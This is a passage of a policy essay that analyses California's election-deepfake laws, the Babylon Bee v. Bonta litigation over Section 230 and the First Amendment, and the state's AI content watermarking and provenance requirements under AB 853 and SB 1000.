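In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655*, dated August 20, 2025, Mendez held that Section 230, a federal law, preempts (overrides) AB 2655, and expressly did not decide the free speech claims. The timeline in Alliance Defending Freedom's *The Babylon Bee v. Bonta* states that a court found both California laws "unconstitutional" on August 29, 2025, which is correct for AB 2839 but misleading for AB 2655. Alliance Defending Freedom describes the ruling accurately in its appeal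 brief. The legal ground matters because Congress could remove the Section 230 obstacle by amending that law, but it could not fix a First Amendment violation by statute.

The injunction protects only X and Rumble, as the state had requested. A week later, in the *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025), California agreed not to enforce the law against any other online service that Section 230 covers, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, so Mendez did not need to decide the free speech claims of Kohls, Rickert and the Babylon Bee. The agreement ends if an appeals court vacates his judgment. It binds the attorney general and the secretary of state but not candidates. A candidate could in theory still sue a platform, though the platform would invoke Section 230 in its defense.

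### The appeal

In January 2026, Bonta asked the Ninth Circuit to reinstate the law in *Babylon Bee v. Bonta*, No. 25-6138. The state concedes that a company acts as a publisher when it chooses what to carry. But it argues that platforms are not acting as publishers when they comply with AB 2655, because the law leaves them no choice about the posts it covers. X replies that Section 230 forbids holding a company liable for not removing a post. X's argument is stronger, because California's theory would let a state avoid Section 230 by making its orders stricter.

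California also argues that Section 230 doesn't bar AB 2655, because Section 230 bars duties to monitor users' posts and AB 2655 only requires platforms to respond to reports. This is true of most of the final law, but not of the rule about copies. The argument will probably fail anyway, because the Ninth Circuit has applied Section 230 to duties to remove content as well as to monitor it.

Finally, the state argues that platforms would be liable for disobeying a statute, not for publishing. It cites a Fifth Circuit decision that let a claim proceed against Salesforce for selling software to a company that it allegedly knew, or should have known, was involved in sex trafficking. The plaintiffs answer that Salesforce could have met its duty by refusing the sale, whereas a platform can obey AB 2655 only by removing or labeling what its users post. X adds that every statute creates a duty to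 follow the law, so California's argument would leave Section 230 with no force against any statute.

Rumble, Kohls, Rickert and the Babylon Bee also ask the court to uphold the judgment on First Amendment grounds, and X joins that request. As part of their evidence, their expert Lucas warns that a ban that catches only some fakes could give viewers a false sense of security about the rest. This is plausible, but it applies equally to platforms' voluntary moderation.

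X's law firm, Cahill (2026), counts eleven outside briefs on the challengers' side. NetChoice, a technology trade group, focuses on Section 230, the difficulty of telling malicious deepfakes from satire, and over-removal. WLF's *The Babylon Bee v. Bonta* (2026) summarizes a brief that relies first on Section 230 and then on the First Amendment. The Liberty Justice Center (2026) argues that counterspeech is enough. In the district court, the Campaign Legal Center had joined EPIC in supporting the state.

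The appeal appears to be still pending, with no sign of oral argument or a decision since the plaintiffs filed their briefs in March 2026. In August, a Ninth Circuit panel held in a different case, *California v. Meta*, that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge denies it Section 230 immunity. Cope (2026) criticizes that holding in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*. The ruling does not affect X and Rumble, which already have a final judgment. But if AB 2655 came back into force, a platform that lost an early Section 230 motion in federal court might have to fight the whole case before it could appeal, which would give it another reason to delete the post.

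If the Ninth Circuit reverses on Section 230 and decides nothing else, the free speech claims will return to Mendez. AB 2655's parody exemption would help the state, but the law uses the same test of harm to a candidate's "electoral prospects" that he found to be vague and to discriminate by viewpoint in AB 2839, so California would probably lose again.

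## Marking AI content at its source, and Harris's wider writing

Both election laws require someone to decide whether a particular fake is false and harmful. AB 3211, which CITED sponsored the same year, would have avoided that problem by requiring AI companies to mark everything their systems made and platforms to show users the marks. The bill died in the state Senate in August 2024, but parts of it became law a year later in AB 853.

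### AB 3211

Assemblymember Buffy Wicks introduced the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024) describes the June version, which required developers to put an invisible, "maximally indelible" watermark in images, video, audio and text, and to give the public a free decoder. Developers also had to keep a searchable database of everything their systems made that could pass for real. Platforms had to label posts as synthetic, partly synthetic, authentic or of unknown origin, and try to detect unmarked AI content. The maximum penalty was $1 million or 5 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever was greater.

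The Assembly passed the bill 62 to 0. SEIU California (a labor group), the Center for Countering Digital Hate and San Francisco's Board of Supervisors supported it. The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups opposed it, as did Oakland Privacy, which wanted a narrower bill aimed at the most troubling content.

In TechNet's *Floor Alert AB 3211 (Wicks)* (2024), the trade groups wrote that no program could watermark text, and that University of Maryland researchers had broken every available watermark and forged marks on other images. They added that people might stop noticing labels that appeared on everything, including art and satire. They also objected that a company that tried to comply with AB 3211 and failed could lose 5 percent of its revenue, while someone who deliberately deceived voters would owe only damages under AB 2839.

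The point about text was soon out of date, because Google announced a text watermark that May. The complaint about penalties was fair, and Wicks agreed to cap them at $50,000, or $500,000 for intentional or grossly negligent violations. She also agreed to delay the bill's requirements until July 2026.

By late August, OpenAI supported the bill, according to Reuters' *OpenAI supports California AI bill requiring 'watermarking' of synthetic content* (2024). TechRepublic's *OpenAI, Microsoft, and Adobe Back California's AI Watermarking Bill* reports that Adobe and Microsoft did too. OpenAI had already announced that it would attach provenance data to ChatGPT's images, so the bill would partly have held competitors to OpenAI's own practice. But on August 31 the Senate moved AB 3211 to its inactive file at Senator Gonzalez's request, according to CalMatters' *AB 3211* (2024), though the reason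 is unclear.

### What the law now requires

The legislature did pass a narrower bill in 2024, Senator Josh Becker's SB 942, which created the California AI Transparency Act and applied only to AI developers. Wicks's AB 853, which CITED sponsored, extended the act in 2025 to platforms, websites that host AI models and makers of recording devices. It passed the Senate 30 to 6 and the Assembly 60 to 4, according to LegiScan's *CA AB853* (2025), and Newsom signed it on October 13. On September 30, 2026, SB 1000 changed the act for developers and AB 2713 changed it for platforms.

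| Who | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Embed hidden data in images, video and audio that names the company and the system, gives the time and date, and says whether the system created or altered the content; offer a free tool that reads it | August 2, 2026; revised September 30, 2026 |
| Websites that offer AI models for download | Do not knowingly offer a model that fails to add the hidden data | January 1, 2027 |
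| Social media, file-sharing, mass-messaging and search platforms with over 2 million monthly users | Detect standard provenance data, show users what it says about the content's origin, let them inspect it, and do not knowingly strip it | January 1, 2027 |
| Makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders | Embed the maker, device, time and date by default, where feasible | Devices first produced for sale in California from January 1, 2028 |

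The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) sets a penalty of $5,000 per violation and counts each day as a separate violation. If a court counted only one violation per day, a company that ignored a duty for a year would owe about $1.8 million, far less than the penalty first proposed in AB 3211. Only the attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels can sue.

SB 1000, reproduced by CalMatters (2026), removed the threshold that had limited developers' duties to systems with more than a million monthly users. It also ended their duty to offer users a visible label for what they create. Becker argued that visible labels lead people to assume that anything unlabeled is real. CITED objected that they are "the most accessible way" for consumers to learn where content came from (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *California AI Transparency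 Act*, 2026). CITED is right about accessibility, but the label was optional for the person making the image, and a forger would have left it off.

CITED had already lost more important provisions in 2025. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) describes the May version of AB 853, which required conspicuous labels on posts and banned tools designed mainly to remove hidden marks. The Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, objected that the bill was premature because the tools needed to comply were not fully developed or widely available. The final law requires an interface instead of conspicuous labels and does not ban removal tools.

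Harris defended the law in print four days after Newsom signed it. In *California Is Getting its 'AI Act' Together*, Liebert and Harris (2025) wrote that it would require platforms to "identify AI-generated content". That description is broader than the law's text, which requires platforms to read marks already there. They conceded that none of that year's technology laws was a panacea.

A David Harris also testified on AB 853 on April 22, April 29 and July 15, 2025, according to CalMatters' *David Harris*, an entry in its database of legislative hearings. He is probably David Evan Harris, who advised the bill's sponsor and had testified often the year before. But the entry gives no middle name or employer, and it describes the witness as an advocate, a lobbyist and a state agency representative in different places.

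### One image, marked and unmarked

Suppose that in February 2027 someone asks a commercial image generator for a picture of a poll worker throwing ballots into a dumpster. The generator can attach cryptographically signed provenance data to the picture, using C2PA, a standard backed by Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. If anyone later changes the picture or the data, the signature no longer matches. The generator can also put an invisible watermark in the picture itself.

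The law requires hidden data that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as is technically feasible, but does not prescribe either method. C2PA data alone may not meet that test, because anyone can delete it from the file. But TechInformed explains that if a watermark survives, software can use it to find a copy of the data stored elsewhere.

The user then posts the picture on a large social network. The network must detect the provenance data, leave it in place and tell users which AI system made the picture. A suspicious viewer can also upload the picture to the developer's free detection tool. That tool only has to recognize the developer's own output, and *Detecting AI fingerprints* (Srinivasan, 2024) notes that a developer can build detectors only for its own watermark. Someone who does not know which generator made a picture may therefore have to try several tools.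 The post stays up throughout, because the law's requirements do not depend on whether the picture is false or whom it hurts.

The forger could instead download a model, disable its marking and make the same picture at home. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, a popular downloadable image model, deleting a single line of code disabled the marking. The developer duties would not apply to the forger, because they have not released the altered model to the public. The original developer must act within 72 hours if it knows that an identifiable licensee has disabled the marking, but it has no duty to check for this. Model-hosting websites cannot knowingly offer the altered version, but that ban does not affect a forger who already has it.

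When the forger posts this picture, the network finds no provenance data. AB 3211 would have required the network to look for other signs of AI and to label the picture as unknown if it found no data about its origin. Under the current law, viewers learn at most that the picture has no provenance data, which is also true of a genuine photo from an older phone. The duty on device makers is meant to change this. If most real photos carried a record of the camera that took them, a missing record would be somewhat suspicious. But this will take years, because the duty covers only new devices and people keep their old phones.

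Marks can also discredit real pictures. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes how someone could feed a genuine photo into a generator and get back the same picture with an AI watermark. A politician caught on camera could use that copy to claim the original was fake. SB 1000 may help a little, because the hidden data must now distinguish content the system altered from content it created. AB 2713 (CalMatters, 2026) addresses another kind of forgery. If a platform lets users download provenance data, the data must be in a format that users cannot easily attach to unrelated content.

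Marking AI content would not help with the trimmed JD Vance clip that X cited against AB 2655, because an ordinary edit, made without AI, reversed the clip's meaning.

### Harris's test of Meta's plan

In February 2024, Meta promised to label AI images on Facebook, Instagram and Threads when it could detect industry-standard markers. Harris and Lawrence Norden criticized the promise the next month in *Meta's AI Watermarking Plan Is Flimsy, at Best*, an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. Harris and Norden, neither of whom is an engineer, generated an image with OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and uploaded it to a verification website, which correctly identified its source. When they uploaded a screenshot of the image, the website found no sign of AI.

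They also pointed out that Meta's system could catch only fakes made with tools that add markers, and that most downloadable models did not add them. Like AB 3211, the article called for "maximally indelible" watermarks.

The article uses "watermark" loosely. The screenshot removed provenance data attached to the file, but a watermark in the image itself is more likely to survive. The test therefore showed that Meta had chosen a weak method, not that marking cannot work. Wicks answered similar criticism of AB 3211 by saying that no system is perfect, but that marking makes deception harder and riskier. This seems right for the many people who share a fake they didn't make, since they have no reason to strip the marks. It is less convincing for a determined forger, who can try to remove them by taking a screenshot.

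### How labels have performed

In October 2025, the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA data to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and they had to open the description to see the notice. The generator had supplied the data, so the platforms were responsible for the failure. The test is good evidence for AB 853, which addresses this problem, though the law's requirements for platforms do not begin until 2027.

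In March 2026, Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, urged Meta to use its own tools against deceptive AI content. In July, Meta introduced Content Seal, an invisible watermark for images from its new model. The Verge's *Meta made its own AI detection system* judged Content Seal less accessible and less reliable than SynthID, Google's watermark.

Neal Krawetz, a security researcher, found that SynthID detected about 95 percent of marked images in practice, against a claimed 99.97 percent, according to a news summary by NeuronFeed. At the measured rate, SynthID would miss about 500 of every 10,000 marked images, rather than 3. Krawetz also found that Adobe's TrustMark and Meta's Stable Signature fell short of their claims. A detector that catches 95 percent of marked images is still useful, and platforms that ignore the marks are a bigger problem.

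### Downloadable models

In June 2023, Harris wrote an article for the Guardian, *AI is already causing unintended harm*, after someone leaked LLaMA, a language model that Meta had shared with researchers. He feared that bad actors would use it to spread disinformation. A company can refuse requests, mark the output and ban users when people use its model through its website, but not when they run a copy on their own computers.

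Defenders of open models ask how much harm a downloadable model enables beyond what people can already do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) develop this test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They also describe the benefits of open models: outside researchers can examine them, more people can build on them, and a few companies have less control over what AI may do.

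Open models seem to add little to the harm from election fakes, because every commercial tool the Brennan Center tried in 2026 produced convincing fakes. But once commercial tools mark everything they produce, a forger will need an open model to make an unmarked fake, so Harris's concern becomes more relevant as marking improves. The leaked LLaMA wrote text, which California's marking requirements do not cover.

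AB 3211 might have dealt with this, but Understanding AI's *California should rethink its broad and sloppily drafted deepfake bill* warned that it could force Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, to take down most of its generative models. AB 853 keeps a milder version of the rule, which applies only when a website knowingly offers a model that does not add the marks. However, SB 1000 made the problem worse for small developers by removing the user threshold. A student who publishes an image model now has much the same duties as Google, though the student can direct users to someone else's verification tool.

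### Sexual imagery and liability

The case against open models is stronger for sexual deepfakes, which Harris and Norden mentioned in their IEEE Spectrum article as something unmarked models could produce. According to the Assembly privacy committee, open models led to the spread of "nudification" apps and websites, which turn photos of clothed people into fake nudes. The websites had over 200 million visits in the first half of 2024.

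Marking does little for the victims, who are humiliated even if everyone knows the picture is fake. Supporters of open models usually reply that the state should pursue the people who run these services and leave general-purpose models alone. In 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of several such sites. This approach is a good answer for commercial services, but not for a teenager who runs a model at home.

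Harris wants developers to face legal consequences too. On September 17, 2024, the day Newsom signed the two election laws, he testified to a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee. He called voluntary self-regulation a myth and pointed senators to their own proposals for regulating AI, which included legal accountability for developers and watermarks on deepfakes.

He returned to liability the next year in *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability* (Mehta Stein and Harris, 2025), which criticized a report that Newsom had commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, a bill on dangerous AI systems. He and Mehta Stein argued that other industries are liable for injuries their products cause, and that scams, disinformation and nude deepfakes of women and girls were enough evidence to act. But SB 1047 would not have addressed most deepfakes, because it covered only mass casualties or damage above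 $500 million.

The main objection is that developers do not choose what their users make. TechNet raised this in 2026 when it asked for an exemption from SB 1000 for business customers, whose output developers neither know about nor control. Liebert and Harris compare AI rules to seat belt laws, but a deceptive deepfake usually requires someone to intend deception, whereas a faulty seat belt can cause injury without any such intent. Holding developers liable for leaving out a reasonable safeguard would be easier to justify than holding them liable for every fake a user makes. Even that narrower liability could discourage people from releasing open models, because they cannot repair copies others have already downloaded.

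### Would the marking law survive in court?

Courts do not appear to have ruled on these duties yet. The law avoids several faults that Judge Mendez found in AB 2839. It treats a fake of a candidate like any other AI-generated image, so it favors no viewpoint, and nobody has to predict whether an image will lose a candidate votes. Candidates cannot sue under it. Kohls could have posted his parody of Kamala Harris with hidden data in the file, without an on-screen label that would weaken the parody. SB 1000's removal of visible labels, which CITED opposed, may therefore make the law easier to defend.

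But it still compels speech. Since *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, courts have applied a lenient test to rules that require businesses to disclose plain facts about their own products. The name of an AI system and the time it made an image look like such facts. They are much less contentious than the definitions of hate speech and misinformation that another California law required platforms to report. The Ninth Circuit blocked that requirement in 2024.

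Challengers could answer that the data is embedded in a user's image, which may be art or political speech. If a court then applied strict scrutiny, the law's breadth would count against it, because the state would have to explain why preventing deception requires marking harmless images too. The data could also threaten anonymity because, although the law restricts personal information, each image must carry a unique identifier that a company might be able to match with its own records.

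Section 230 seriously threatens the platform duties. When Mendez struck down AB 2655, he compared labeling a post to editing it, and X could say the same about displaying provenance data. The state could reply that platforms only have to pass on information about a file, without judging or removing anything. That is a better argument than the state had for AB 2655, but Mendez's reasoning on labels leaves it in doubt. Developers and camera makers would find it harder to invoke Section 230, because their duties concern their own products and not other people's posts. AB 853 also has a severability clause, so those duties could survive even if a court struck down the ones for platforms.
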